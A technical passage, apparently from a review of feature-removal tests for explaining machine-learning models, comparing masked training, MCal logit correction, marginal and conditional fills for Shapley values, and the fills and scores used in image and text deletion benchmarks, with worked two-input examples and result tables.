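The argument for these tests also relies heavily on the expectation that Integrated Gradients should outperform other methods because of its theoretical basis, but the tests are supposed to determine whether it does. When ROAR ranked the method badly, Cai and colleagues concluded that the test was distorted. When their own tests placed it close to random on a Swin transformer, they looked for faults in the method. They may be right in both cases, since they describe plausible ways for Integrated Gradients to fail. For example, for the function (x₁ − x₂)², it gives both features a score of zero at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), although changing either one alone would change the output. But a good ranking for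 Integrated Gradients can't be evidence for a test unless a bad ranking would be evidence against it.

### Training with masks beforehand

A developer can include randomly masked pictures in the original training instead of training a new model for every attribution method. This also avoids mask leakage, because random masks carry no information from any saliency map.

Brocki and Chung call their version feature perturbation augmentation. In a random half of the training batches, they zero out up to about 30% of individual pixels and add zeroed squares of random size. They use the same trained network for every later test. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 74.7%, compared with 76.2% without the augmentation. Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points on Food-101 and 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

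Their score is the gap between the two removal orders, so higher is better. On Food-101, the score for Integrated Gradients rose from 11.6 with ordinary training to 67.7 with masked training. SmoothGrad-Squared, the best method with ordinary training, stayed at 31. With masked training, removing the most negative pixels first made the class score rise before it fell, as it should if those pixels are evidence against the class. With ordinary training, the class score fell immediately.

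These results support Cai and colleagues' view that negative scores are often meaningful. They don't show how much the test itself improved, because the two scores come from different networks, each with its own maps. Masked training may have made the network easier to explain as well as easier to test.

The method assumes the model being explained is the one trained with masks. If a tester instead trains a copy with masks afterwards, that copy may behave differently from the original. For example, random masks will sometimes hide the watermark during training, so the copy may rely on it less than the original does.

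The masks in the test must also resemble those used in training. Brocki and Chung note that random masks protect only against random perturbations, and pixels selected using a saliency map aren't random. A mask that removes 90% of a picture's pixels is also far outside the range they used.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, deal with the second difficulty by limiting how much the test removes. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with up to a chosen share masked at random, and remove no more than that share in the test. If the limit is 10% of a 196-patch picture and a map marks 60 patches as important, the test removes 19 of the 60 at random, then repeats this with other random selections.

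To check their test, the researchers made an attribution method progressively worse by adding random errors, so they knew in advance how the versions should rank. Their test recovered that ranking better than earlier tests did, on images, text and time series. This is a much better check than agreement with theory, although it assumes that the original method was reasonably faithful. Removing only a few patches at a time also has a drawback, because if the model can recognise the dog from any part of its body, the remaining 41 patches may keep the score high.

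In text, masked training may not reduce accuracy. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes language models fine-tuned on a mixture of complete and masked sentences. They performed as well as ordinary models, and better on some tasks, but needed roughly twice as much training. The paper also reports a check in which every word is masked. A model that handles masks properly should do as well as always guessing the most common class. The models with masked training met this baseline, while those with ordinary training fell below it.

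### MCal

MCal, which Sridhar and colleagues published in March 2026, leaves the model alone and corrects its outputs. It works on the logits, the raw class scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. If z is the list of logits for a masked input, MCal replaces it with

R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. With m classes, there are m² + m numbers to fit.

If black patches raised the "healthy" logit by 2 in every brain scan, setting the "healthy" entry of b to −2 and leaving the rest unchanged would remove the bias. The matrix W also allows the correction to scale the logits or combine those of different classes.

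To fit W and b, Sridhar and colleagues mask random parts of many inputs and minimise

L(W, b) = average of CrossEntropy(R(f(x′)), Class(f(x))),

where f now gives logits, x is the clean input, x′ is its masked version, and Class(f(x)) is the class that the model predicted for the clean input. The cross-entropy is low when the corrected output gives that class a high probability. Writing c for the class and u for the corrected logits, it equals

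ln(Σₖ exp(uₖ)) − u_c.

This is a convex function of u. The model is frozen, so each f(x′) is a fixed list of numbers, and each entry of u is a sum of entries of W and b multiplied by constants. The function is therefore also convex in W and b, and an average of convex functions is convex too. Any minimum the optimiser finds is thus as good as any other. Several settings of W and b may share that minimum, since adding the same constant to every entry of b doesn't change the probabilities.

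Sridhar and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each masking rate. They used a vision transformer for medical images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B for medical exam questions, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, for tabular medical data. The table below gives the missingness bias as a KL divergence, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Fine-tuned on masked inputs | MCal |
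|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI (images) | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (images) | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (images) | 0.187 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (text) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (text) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (tables) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer (tables) | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (tables) | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets. It also takes seconds to fit and needs only the logits, so it can work with some commercial models that outsiders can't retrain. However, the comparison with fine-tuning is uneven because MCal had a separate correction for every masking rate, while fine-tuning produced one model for all of them. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single MCal correction usually did worse than fine-tuning.

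### Can the correction hide real effects?

The target in MCal's objective is always the clean prediction. If that prediction is "tumour", the target is still "tumour" when the mask hides the tumour. The fit therefore penalises every change in the prediction, including changes that happen because the mask removed the evidence.

Suppose a classifier with two classes, "dog" and "cat", depends on the watermark. With the corner covered, it gives "dog" a probability of 0.55 for every dog photograph and 0.45 for every cat photograph. The predicted class is still right, so MCal can lower its loss by increasing the difference between the two logits. Multiplying the difference by 10 raises 0.55 to 0.88, and multiplying it by 20 raises it to 0.98. The loss keeps falling as the multiplier grows. A drop from 0.95 to 0.55 that correctly revealed the classifier's dependence on the watermark would then almost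 disappear.

The effect would usually be smaller in practice, because MCal learns from random masks and many of them would miss the corner. MCal is also limited in what it can restore, because its correction uses only the logits and so gives the same result for any two inputs with the same logits. If covering a tumour leaves exactly the logits of a healthy scan, MCal can't restore "tumour" without also changing its answer for the healthy scan. The main danger is that MCal will hide partial drops, which a removal test often has to detect.

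Sridhar and colleagues don't address this problem, and their results can't rule it out. A correction that returned every masked input to its clean prediction would have zero missingness bias, even if it erased every real effect. They also report that, with MCal, the model's confidence stayed closer to its original level when it was given only the top-ranked features from LIME or SHAP, another popular attribution method. But a correction that restores clean predictions would tend to produce this improvement for any ranking, and they didn't test a random one.

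Their remaining result, on brain scans, is more worrying. Removing the top-ranked features lowered the model's confidence less after the correction than before. Sridhar and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness. But in a removal test, the drop in confidence is the evidence that the features matter, so we would also expect a smaller drop if MCal had hidden part of a real effect. To distinguish these explanations, they would need to compare the drop before and after the correction in a model known to depend on a particular feature, such as a planted watermark.

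## Which causal question each replacement answers

Whether a smaller drop is an improvement depends on what the drop is supposed to measure. Every removal test compares the output for the original input with an average output after the tester redraws part of it:

effect of removal = f(x) − average of f(x_r, X_u).

The original input is x, the part that is kept is x_r, and the new values drawn for the removed part are X_u. Choosing a fill means choosing the distribution of X_u. Zero-filling always uses the same value. A marginal fill draws from p(x_u), the distribution of values across the data, regardless of the kept inputs. A conditional fill draws from p(x_u | x_r), the distribution of values given the kept inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

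### A model that outputs the spurious cue

Suppose a model has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. The input c is a core feature, one with a stable connection to the class, like the dog's body. The input s is a spurious cue, like the watermark. Each is 1 in half of the data, and they agree 90% of the time:

| | s = 1 | s = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 45% | 5% |
| c = 0 | 5% | 45% |

The model ignores c and simply outputs s. For the input (1, 1) its output is 1, and the tester now removes s.

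Zero-filling sets s to 0, so the output falls to 0 and the drop is 1. A marginal fill draws s = 1 half of the time, so the average output is 0.5 and the drop is 0.5. A conditional fill draws s given that c is still 1, so s = 1 in 90% of cases and the drop is 0.1.

The model depends entirely on s, and all three numbers are calculated correctly. The marginal drop compares the actual output with the output expected if the cue were independent of the rest of the input. The conditional drop compares it with the output expected given only c, which is already 0.9, so learning s adds little. Zero-filling gives the full effect here only because 0 is the cue's other value. For the input (0, 0), it would change nothing and show no dependence on s.

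The conditional drop also depends on how closely the cue follows the core feature, although the model stays the same:

| Agreement between c and s | Marginal drop | Conditional drop |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0 |

When a cue always agrees with the rest of the input, a replacement sampled conditional on the rest always restores the cue. The test then shows no effect, even for a model that relies only on that cue.

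### Setting an input and observing it

The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined feature removal using the conditional distribution, but its software sampled from the marginal distribution, which is much easier. Other researchers then tried to bring the software closer to the definition. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the definition should have used the marginal distribution.

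They distinguish a feature of the object from the number that the program receives. In the world, the photographer is a common cause of the watermark and the dog. Inside the computer, the inputs cause the output but not each other, so editing the corner of an image file leaves every other pixel unchanged.

Causal inference distinguishes observing a value from setting it, and writes do(c = 1) for the second. Someone who observes c = 1 in the data should expect s = 1 with a probability of 90%, because c and s are associated. Someone who sets c to 1 in the input file learns nothing about s, which is still 1 half of the time. In general,

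average of f under do(x_r) = average of f(x_r, X_u), with X_u drawn from p(x_u).

The right-hand side is the marginal fill, so a tester who wants to know how the inputs affect the output should use that fill, and doesn't need to know how the features cause one another in the world.

The intervention breaks the link between the remaining inputs and the removed ones, but the removed inputs keep their natural dependence on each other. For an image, the whole replacement region therefore comes from one picture, since drawing each pixel from a different picture would give noise.

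### Credit for an input the model ignores

If a model ignores an input, removing that input alone can't change the output under any fill. In the example, removing c from (1, 1) always gives a drop of zero. The conditional fill causes a different problem when the tester removes several inputs.

Much of the literature discusses this problem in terms of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For a model, the inputs are the members. The calculation starts with every input removed, restores them one at a time, and records how much the average output rises when each input is restored. An input's Shapley value is the average of these rises over all possible orders of restoration.

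With two inputs there are only two orders. With every input removed, the average output is 0.5, and with both restored it is 1. Restoring s alone always gives 1. Restoring c alone gives 0.5 with a marginal fill, since c tells that fill nothing, and 0.9 with a conditional fill. The Shapley values for s are therefore

marginal: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5,

conditional: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3.

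The two inputs' values must add up to the total rise of 0.5, so c gets 0 with the marginal fill and 0.2 with the conditional one. The conditional fill therefore gives 40% of the credit to an input the model never uses. Janzing and colleagues use the example of perfect agreement, where the conditional fill gives 0.25 to each input.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports the same effect in a linear model that predicts diabetes progression from ten measurements. The model used only three of them, but the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven. *Null importance* (2026) makes the more general point that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on how the researcher defines the output for a subset of inputs.

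Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, explains the misplaced credit by showing that conditional Shapley values for two inputs average the results of assuming that c causes s and of assuming that s causes c. Under the first assumption, c gets credit for its supposed effect on s.

| Assumed causal link | Credit for s | Credit for c |
|---|---|---|
| c causes s | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| s causes c | 0.5 | 0 |
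| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Neither link exists among the inputs to the program. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation and is fundamentally unsound. In his formula for linear models, the error grows with the correlation between inputs. If two standardised inputs have correlation ρ, and the model gives the second weight β and ignores the first, the first still receives credit of ρβx₁/2, where x₁ is its value. In the example, ρ is 0.8, β is 0.5 and x₁ is 1 after standardising, which again gives 0.2.

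A removal test that uses a conditional fill has the same problem. Suppose a faithful map ranks s first and a wrong map ranks c first. Removing s and then c takes the average output from 1 to 0.9 to 0.5, so most of the drop comes when the tester removes the input that the model ignores. The areas under the deletion curves are:

| Fill | Faithful map (s first) | Wrong map (c first) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
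| Zero | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| Marginal | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.250 |
| Conditional | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.050 |

The faithful map still scores better with the conditional fill, but noise could easily hide the difference. With perfect agreement, the two maps would tie.

### Experiments that assume their answer

Both sides have published experiments, but many of these can't settle the dispute because their measure of success already favours one fill.

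Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, define the true Shapley value with the conditional distribution, and show that their methods, which estimate that distribution, come closer to the true value than software that assumes independence. Janzing and colleagues test linear models and define the correct credit for an input as its weight times its difference from its average. For a linear model, that is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal method was certain to score better on this test.

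These experiments do show that the choice matters in practice. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, many of them strongly correlated. For one customer, the conditional method attributed the largest increase in predicted risk to one group of features, while the standard software attributed the largest decrease to the same group.

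*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that each side is right about a different task. The first task concerns an applicant who wants to know what to change to get a loan. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to the average, one after another, and recorded the predicted risk of default. The marginal ranking lowered the risk much faster. This result too was nearly guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average in their logistic model changes the log odds by that feature's marginal Shapley value. But the test does match what the applicant wants to know.

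Their second task was to find the genes that determine a response to a drug. They took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, made up a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had ignored. This is better evidence for conditional fills, since the researchers knew the answer independently of either definition. But they used the model only as a means of learning about biology, whereas the purpose of a removal test is to learn about the model itself.

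Even for the biological question, a conditional fill may be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues trained a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and got similar results with marginal Shapley values. Training the model took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

### Impossible inputs

The main objection to marginal fills is that they combine values that don't belong together. Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) uses a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. Redrawing the third column on its own produces rows where it no longer equals that product. A model has learned nothing about such rows, but its outputs for them still affect the explanation.

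Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that a marginal fill can produce many wrong explanations. They generated points with 20 features that normally all have about the same value, either near 0 or near 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features had the opposite value from the other fifteen. A detector learned to identify the outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation should give those five features the most credit. With a marginal fill, about a quarter of the explanations failed this test when the data had very little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. Far fewer failed with a conditional fill. The marginal fill failed because it mixes values from different points, which creates new outliers that the detector then flags.

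A dishonest developer can exploit the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which a model discriminates on real data but behaves differently on the unrealistic inputs that a marginal fill creates, so the explanation makes the model look fair.

Rozenfeld replies that these are practical problems, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, whereas the conditional approach is flawed in principle. The distinction is fair, but it is little help to someone testing an image classifier. When Jain and colleagues' classifier labelled blacked-out photographs as crossword puzzles, that was also a practical problem, and it made the test useless.

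Impossible combinations are different from rare ones. No real row will contain a wrong product, so the model's output for such a row hardly matters. A dog photograph without the watermark may be rare in the training data, but users will submit many of them. The input (1, 0) is where a model that uses the cue goes wrong, so a tester looking for spurious cues has to find out what the model does there.

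Frye and colleagues consider it an advantage that conditional Shapley values are the same for any two models that agree on all real data. Suppose c and s always agree in training, and one model outputs c while another outputs s. The conditional values are 0.25 for each input in both models. The marginal values are 0.5 for the input the model uses and 0 for the other, so only the marginal values can be used to tell which model will fail when the watermark disappears.

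### Proxies and indirect discrimination

Some audits are meant to give credit to an input the model doesn't use. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, in which lenders turned down applicants from certain neighbourhoods and so discriminated by race without asking about it. In the two-input example, let c be the applicant's race and s the neighbourhood, which is the only input the model uses. A marginal fill gives race no credit, which describes the program correctly but could mislead an auditor. The conditional value of 0.2 reflects that race predicts the decision.

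Frye and colleagues demonstrated this with census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the input for sex. The new model made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, but the conditional values were similar for both models. Anyone who used the marginal value to check whether the penalty had made the predictions more equal would have wrongly concluded that it had.

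Conditional credit can also raise a false alarm. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that obeys a fairness rule against using a certain feature. The conditional method gives the feature credit anyway, so an auditor may conclude that the model broke the rule. Which result is misleading depends on whether the rule concerns the model's inputs or the decisions that different groups receive. Chen and colleagues note that other methods, such as correlation analysis, can also identify proxies.

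The size of conditional credit is also hard to interpret, because it depends on which columns the auditor includes. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature changes every feature's share. With a second copy of s in the two-input example, their formulas give 0.18 to each copy and 0.13 to c, instead of 0.3 to s and 0.2 to c. The model's behaviour hasn't changed, but an auditor who looked only at the original s would think it had become much less important.

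They call the choice between the fills a catch-22, because a conditional fill requires a model of how the features relate to each other and a marginal fill requires outputs for unrealistic inputs. In practice, users often get whichever fill is their software's default. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent versions of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for explaining decision-tree models, default to the marginal version. It also notes that two packages with conditional versions, shapr and xplainfi, don't give confidence intervals with established guarantees for the conditional values.

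### Restricting the test to realistic inputs

A compromise is to intervene on the inputs as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but throw away any result that looks unrealistic. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, call their version ManifoldShap. The tester first chooses a region Z of realistic inputs, for example with an out-of-distribution detector. The average output then becomes

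average of f(x_r, X_u), with X_u drawn from p(x_u), counting only the draws for which (x_r, X_u) is in Z.

The researchers tested ManifoldShap on a model that outputs the first of two inputs, where the inputs had a correlation of 0.85. Conditional values ranked the unused second input as most important for more than 30% of the points. ManifoldShap did so for 4%, and marginal values never did. The researchers then changed the model outside a region that contained 99.9% of the data. After this change, marginal values ranked the second input as most important for more than half of the points, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

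The result depends heavily on Z. In the example with c and s, if all four combinations count as realistic, ManifoldShap assigns 0.5 to s and 0 to c, the same as the marginal fill. If only the two common combinations count, it assigns 0.25 to each, which is further from the marginal values than the conditional fill's 0.3 for s and 0.2 for c. A tester whose detector rejects unwatermarked dogs would lose the cases that show the model's dependence on the watermark.

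Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the inputs makes the causal answer less accurate, especially when realistic inputs are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. Photographs are an extreme case because almost every possible arrangement of pixels is noise.

*RelShap* (2026) preserves only known rules between features, such as when the data owner calculated one column from another. When the original column is present, the method calculates the derived column from it instead of redrawing it. This avoids some impossible rows, but in the paper's linear example it also moves half of the derived column's credit to the original. If the model used only the derived column, the original would still get as much credit.

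Li and Ting's *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025; AAAI 2026) goes further and rules out all artificial inputs. By their definition, an attribution is valid only if the data distribution supports it. Their method, DFAX, never runs the model on an altered input. For each feature, it takes the real inputs that the model assigns to the class in question, computes the share whose value is similar to that of the input being explained, and subtracts the same share among all other real inputs.

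In the two-input example, every input that the model assigns to class 1 has s = 1, and none of the others do, so s scores 1 − 0 = 1. For c, the shares are 90% and 10%, so it scores 0.8 even though the model ignores it. If s and c always agreed, both would score 1. Li and Ting accept that methods with artificial inputs serve a different purpose, understanding the model over the whole input space, but they see few practical uses for it. Finding spurious cues is one practical use, because real data in which two features always agree, like POMELO's blond hair and blue eyes, can't show which of them the model depends on.

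### Where image fills fall

Counting can't supply the conditional distribution for photographs, because no two of them share the same surviving pixels. Sundararajan and Najmi show what happens to the counting approach when every value in an input is unique: all features get equal credit, whatever the model does. The usual image fills therefore only approximate the kinds defined above:

| Method | Closest to | Main difference |
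|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or mean colour | One fixed value | The colour may itself be evidence |
| Patch from the same place in a random picture | Marginal fill | Visible edges around the patch |
| Neighbour filling | Conditional fill | One smooth guess from nearby pixels |
| Generative filling | Conditional fill | Limited by what the generator has learned |

Frye and colleagues illustrate a marginal fill with handwritten digits. They keep some pixels of one digit and take the rest from other digits, which produces jumbles of broken strokes. In the dog photograph, the tester would paste in upper corners from randomly chosen pictures.

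In the watermark example, the probability of "dog" is 0.95 with the watermark and 0.55 without it, but a perfect inpainter gave a drop of only 0.08. If 10% of all training pictures carry the watermark and the pasted corners have no other effect, the average probability with a marginal fill is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.59. The drop is then 0.36, close to the full effect of 0.40.

Neighbour filling, such as noisy linear imputation, conditions only on nearby pixels. These carry no information about the dog in the middle of the image, so the method can remove a watermark that a good inpainter would restore.

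FUD doesn't fit neatly into the table. Its class term pushes the fill away from the conditional distribution, but the fill still depends on the remaining pixels, so it isn't marginal either.

Training a model to handle missing patches also leads to a conditional answer. Covert and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers to reproduce the original predictions with some patches missing. The best any model can do at that task is to output the average original prediction over all pictures that share the surviving patches, which is what a conditional fill gives. Frye and colleagues use the same kind of training as one of their two ways to compute conditional Shapley values. For the dog photograph without its corner, a perfectly trained model would output 0.87, the same as the perfect inpainter.

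Retraining a classifier without the removed inputs, as in ROAR, gives a similar result. Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a person had taken LSD, based on their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of these inputs and calculated Shapley values from the models' accuracy. These values matched the original model's conditional Shapley values but not its marginal ones. As a model approaches the best possible predictor, its conditional values increasingly describe how well each input predicts the label, regardless of which inputs the model uses.

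### Realism and independence

When inputs are dependent, no fill can both keep to the data's natural frequencies and vary one input independently of the rest, because some combinations of values are rarer than they would be under independence. In the example, (1, 0) makes up 5% of the data but would make up 25% if c and s were independent. A fill that varies s without regard to c must therefore produce (1, 0) more often than it occurs in the data, and a fill can only avoid this by letting c influence s.

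Taufiq and colleagues prove a limit on how close a fill can come to the marginal one if it produces only realistic inputs. If a tester wants results that can't change when the model changes outside the realistic region Z, every redrawn input must lie within Z. The distance between two fills is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The smallest possible distance between such a fill and the marginal one is the probability that a marginal draw falls outside Z. If c and s always agree, half of the marginal draws for (1, 1) are unrealistic, so this minimum is 0.5. ManifoldShap achieves the minimum, and better generative models can't reduce it.

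Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the conflict by describing the data in terms of independent underlying factors and varying those instead. Marginal and conditional fills would then be the same. But a spurious cue and the core features can't both be among those independent factors, because both predict the label in the training data.

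## Choosing a replacement and checking the test

A tester who knows which causal question to ask still has to pick a particular fill, and that choice can decide which attribution method wins. A model with two inputs is enough to show this. Take f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 5), where the output is 8. Replacing input *i*, which has weight wᵢ, with the value bᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ × (xᵢ − bᵢ).

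With zero-filling, removing x₁ lowers the output by 3 × 1 = 3 and removing x₂ lowers it by 1 × 5 = 5, so x₂ ranks first. If neighbour filling replaces x₁ with 0 and x₂ with 4, the drops are 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 and 1 × (5 − 4) = 1, so x₁ ranks first.

Now compare two attribution methods. Plain gradients score each input by its weight, which gives (3, 1). Gradient × input multiplies the weight by the value, which gives (3, 5). The areas under their deletion curves, where lower is better, are:

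| Fill | Plain gradients (x₁ first) | Gradient × input (x₂ first) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Neighbour values | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Neither method has made a mistake about the model. Each wins under the fill that matches its own definition of importance.

### Eleven fills and an unstable ranking

Picard and colleagues prove two propositions of this kind for linear models. With zero-filling, any method that ranks inputs by weight times value gets the best deletion score. These methods include gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion, which covers one input at a time. When the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed input, plain gradients and SmoothGrad score best, because they rank inputs by weight alone.

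The second proof seems to have a sign error. This noise raises an input by 0.5 on average, so in the example it raises the output by 1.5 when added to x₁ and by 0.5 when added to x₂. Starting with x₂ therefore gives the lowest curve, which is the reverse of the gradient ranking. Subtracting the noise would fix the proposition. With either sign, the best order under this fill depends only on the weights, so the broader conclusion that the fill determines the best method still holds.

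They also tested the deletion metric on a ResNet-50, using more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The eleven fills were five kinds of single colour, two kinds of noise, two ways of shuffling the removed pixels, and two ways of scrambling the picture's spatial frequencies. The rankings changed so much between fills that the researchers consider deletion unreliable for comparing methods. Deletion rankings were equally unstable on a vision transformer.

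Insertion rankings on the ResNet-50 were much more stable across fills. The researchers trace this to the strongly out-of-distribution pictures that supply 80% of the insertion score. Insertion favours whichever map gets the model back to familiar input fastest, and that advantage is much the same for every fill. The stable ranking may therefore reflect how the network handles out-of-distribution pictures.

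### Removing information while staying realistic

Picard and colleagues tested whether any fill avoids these problems. They measured information removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell as the fill replaced more of the picture. They measured realism by the distance, in the network's internal features, between each altered picture and the nearest training picture. The fills that removed more information also produced less realistic pictures.

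The first measure can't fully separate the two properties, because class scores may also fall when a picture is strange. Some of the apparent removal could be due to distribution shift.

The researchers also gave the network pictures that contained only fill, and it confidently predicted a class for some of the eight fills they tried. This check takes a minute to run. If the network confidently predicts a class from a fill alone, the fill itself is adding evidence for that class.

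Their proposed fill is a single image made for the model under test and used for every photograph. The procedure is:

1. Take the average strength of each spatial frequency in the dataset and keep it fixed, so that the image has some of the statistics of a photograph.
2. Choose a phase for each frequency, which determines where its light and dark bands fall, and convert the result into an image.
3. Run the image through the network up to the layer before the last, and add up the squares of the activations.
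4. Adjust the phases to bring that sum as close to zero as possible.

In symbols, the procedure minimises

‖f_ℓ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))‖²,

where r holds the fixed strengths, φ the phases, F⁻¹ converts frequencies into pixels, and f_ℓ is the network up to the second-to-last layer. If the sum reaches zero, the last layer receives no information about any class and outputs only its own constants.

This fill had a better trade-off than the existing ones, partly because both measures depend on the activations that the procedure pushes towards zero. With zero activations, the class scores shrink to constants, and the distance to the nearest training picture is at most the length of the shortest training feature vector. The guarantee also applies only to the fill as a whole image. A patch of the fill in the middle of a dog photograph has edges and surroundings that the optimisation didn't include.

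They rejected generative fills because these depend on the rest of the picture. Such a fill would, for example, replace the snow behind a husky with more snow. In another example, a diffusion model filled two very different masks, one made of random pixels and one with a clear structure. It rebuilt much the same picture both times, so the two maps got the same deletion score.

### An attempt to cancel the effect of the fill

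In 2024 Blücher and colleagues proposed a way to end the disagreement. They ran removal tests in 40 versions on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five fills, four numbers of superpixels between 25 and 5,000, and two ResNet-50s with different training recipes. They used each version to rank five attribution methods and a random control. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most relevant pixels first and 23 when they removed the least relevant first. They point out that someone who wanted to promote a method could pick a version in which it ranked highest.

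The reference out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score is the probability the model still assigns to the original class after parts of a picture are replaced in random order. A lower score means the filled picture is further outside the model's range. The score's average over all removal levels is the area under the random ranking's curve. In the test versions with the lowest scores, the random ranking beat established attribution methods in both removal orders.

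The score also limits how far a map can beat random order. If the random area is R, the margin is at most R when the most relevant pixels are replaced first, and at most 1 − R when the least relevant are replaced first. With a crude fill where R = 0.2, the margin can therefore reach only 0.2 in the first test but 0.8 in the second. The experiments were consistent with this, as the spread between methods correlated with R at 0.88 for most relevant first and −0.92 for least relevant first.

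The proposed remedy is to add the two improvements over random, which makes R cancel out:

SRG = (LeRF area − R) + (R − MoRF area) = LeRF area − MoRF area.

Symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the gap between the two orders, which Samek and colleagues had proposed in 2015. The 40 versions gave only seven different SRG rankings, which disagreed only about neighbouring methods low in the rankings. Blücher and colleagues concluded that they had resolved the problem.

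When Picard and colleagues calculated SRG for 12 attribution methods and 10 fills, the ranking still depended on the fill. They attribute the difference from the earlier study to its fills, which they think removed too little information. That is probably not the whole explanation, since those fills included the mean colour and patches from other photographs, both of which can lower a network's confidence sharply. Comparing 12 methods instead of five also gives many more pairs that could swap places.

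The linear example suggests a more basic reason, which is that subtracting one order's score from the other's cancels only the part of a fill's effect that is the same for every ranking. For gradient × input, SRG is 4.5 − 3.5 = 1 with zero-filling and 5.5 − 6.5 = −1 with neighbour values. For plain gradients, it is −1 and 1 respectively, so which method scores better still depends on the fill.

Some differences between methods are large enough to persist when the fill changes. In their final comparison, Blücher and colleagues tested maps with a neighbour fill. Shapley values calculated with the same fill had an SRG of 0.47, and those calculated with the mean colour had 0.40. The best method that doesn't remove inputs reached 0.35. Matching the map's fill to the test's fill raised the SRG by 0.07, but Shapley values scored higher than the methods that don't remove inputs even without the match.

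### Highlighted words against random words

ICE, which Basu and Chakraborty published in March 2026, tests explanations of language models by comparing them with chance under each kind of replacement separately. For one text, it works like this:

1. Keep the 20% of tokens that the map ranks highest.
2. Remove the rest, either by deleting them or by replacing them with stretches of text from other examples. The researchers filtered out words that give away the label.
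3. Calculate how much of the prediction survives.
4. Do the same for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens, and count how many of them the map's tokens beat.

The surviving share is

(score with kept tokens − score with empty input) / (score with full text − score with empty input).

In the paper's example, a model gives a short film review a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 0.50 for an empty input. The surviving share is therefore (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. If this is higher than the share for 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

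Deletion may damage any text, but it damages the random versions too, so much of the effect cancels. The researchers tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets, with maps based on attention or on gradients. These are some of the win rates for attention:

| Model and task | Deletion | Text from other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
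| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The 44-point gap in the first row is unusually large. In 12 of 21 combinations of models and short-text tasks, the two win rates for attention differed by less than three points. But other replacements can change the win rate more. In a small test with GPT-2, attention had a win rate of 12.9% when words were replaced with an "unknown word" marker, compared with 59.8% when they were deleted.

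Basu and Chakraborty also report that 18 of 56 combinations did worse than random under deletion. This overstates the problem, because they count every win rate below 50%. Nine of the 18 are between 45% and 50%, and only two are below 40%. The paper's confidence intervals for its less extreme win rates extend about five points on either side, so perhaps half of the 18 can't be distinguished from chance.

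The random sets match the highlighted tokens in number but not in arrangement. Two adjacent highlighted words may form a readable phrase, which two random words rarely do, and a map could do better than the random sets partly for that reason.

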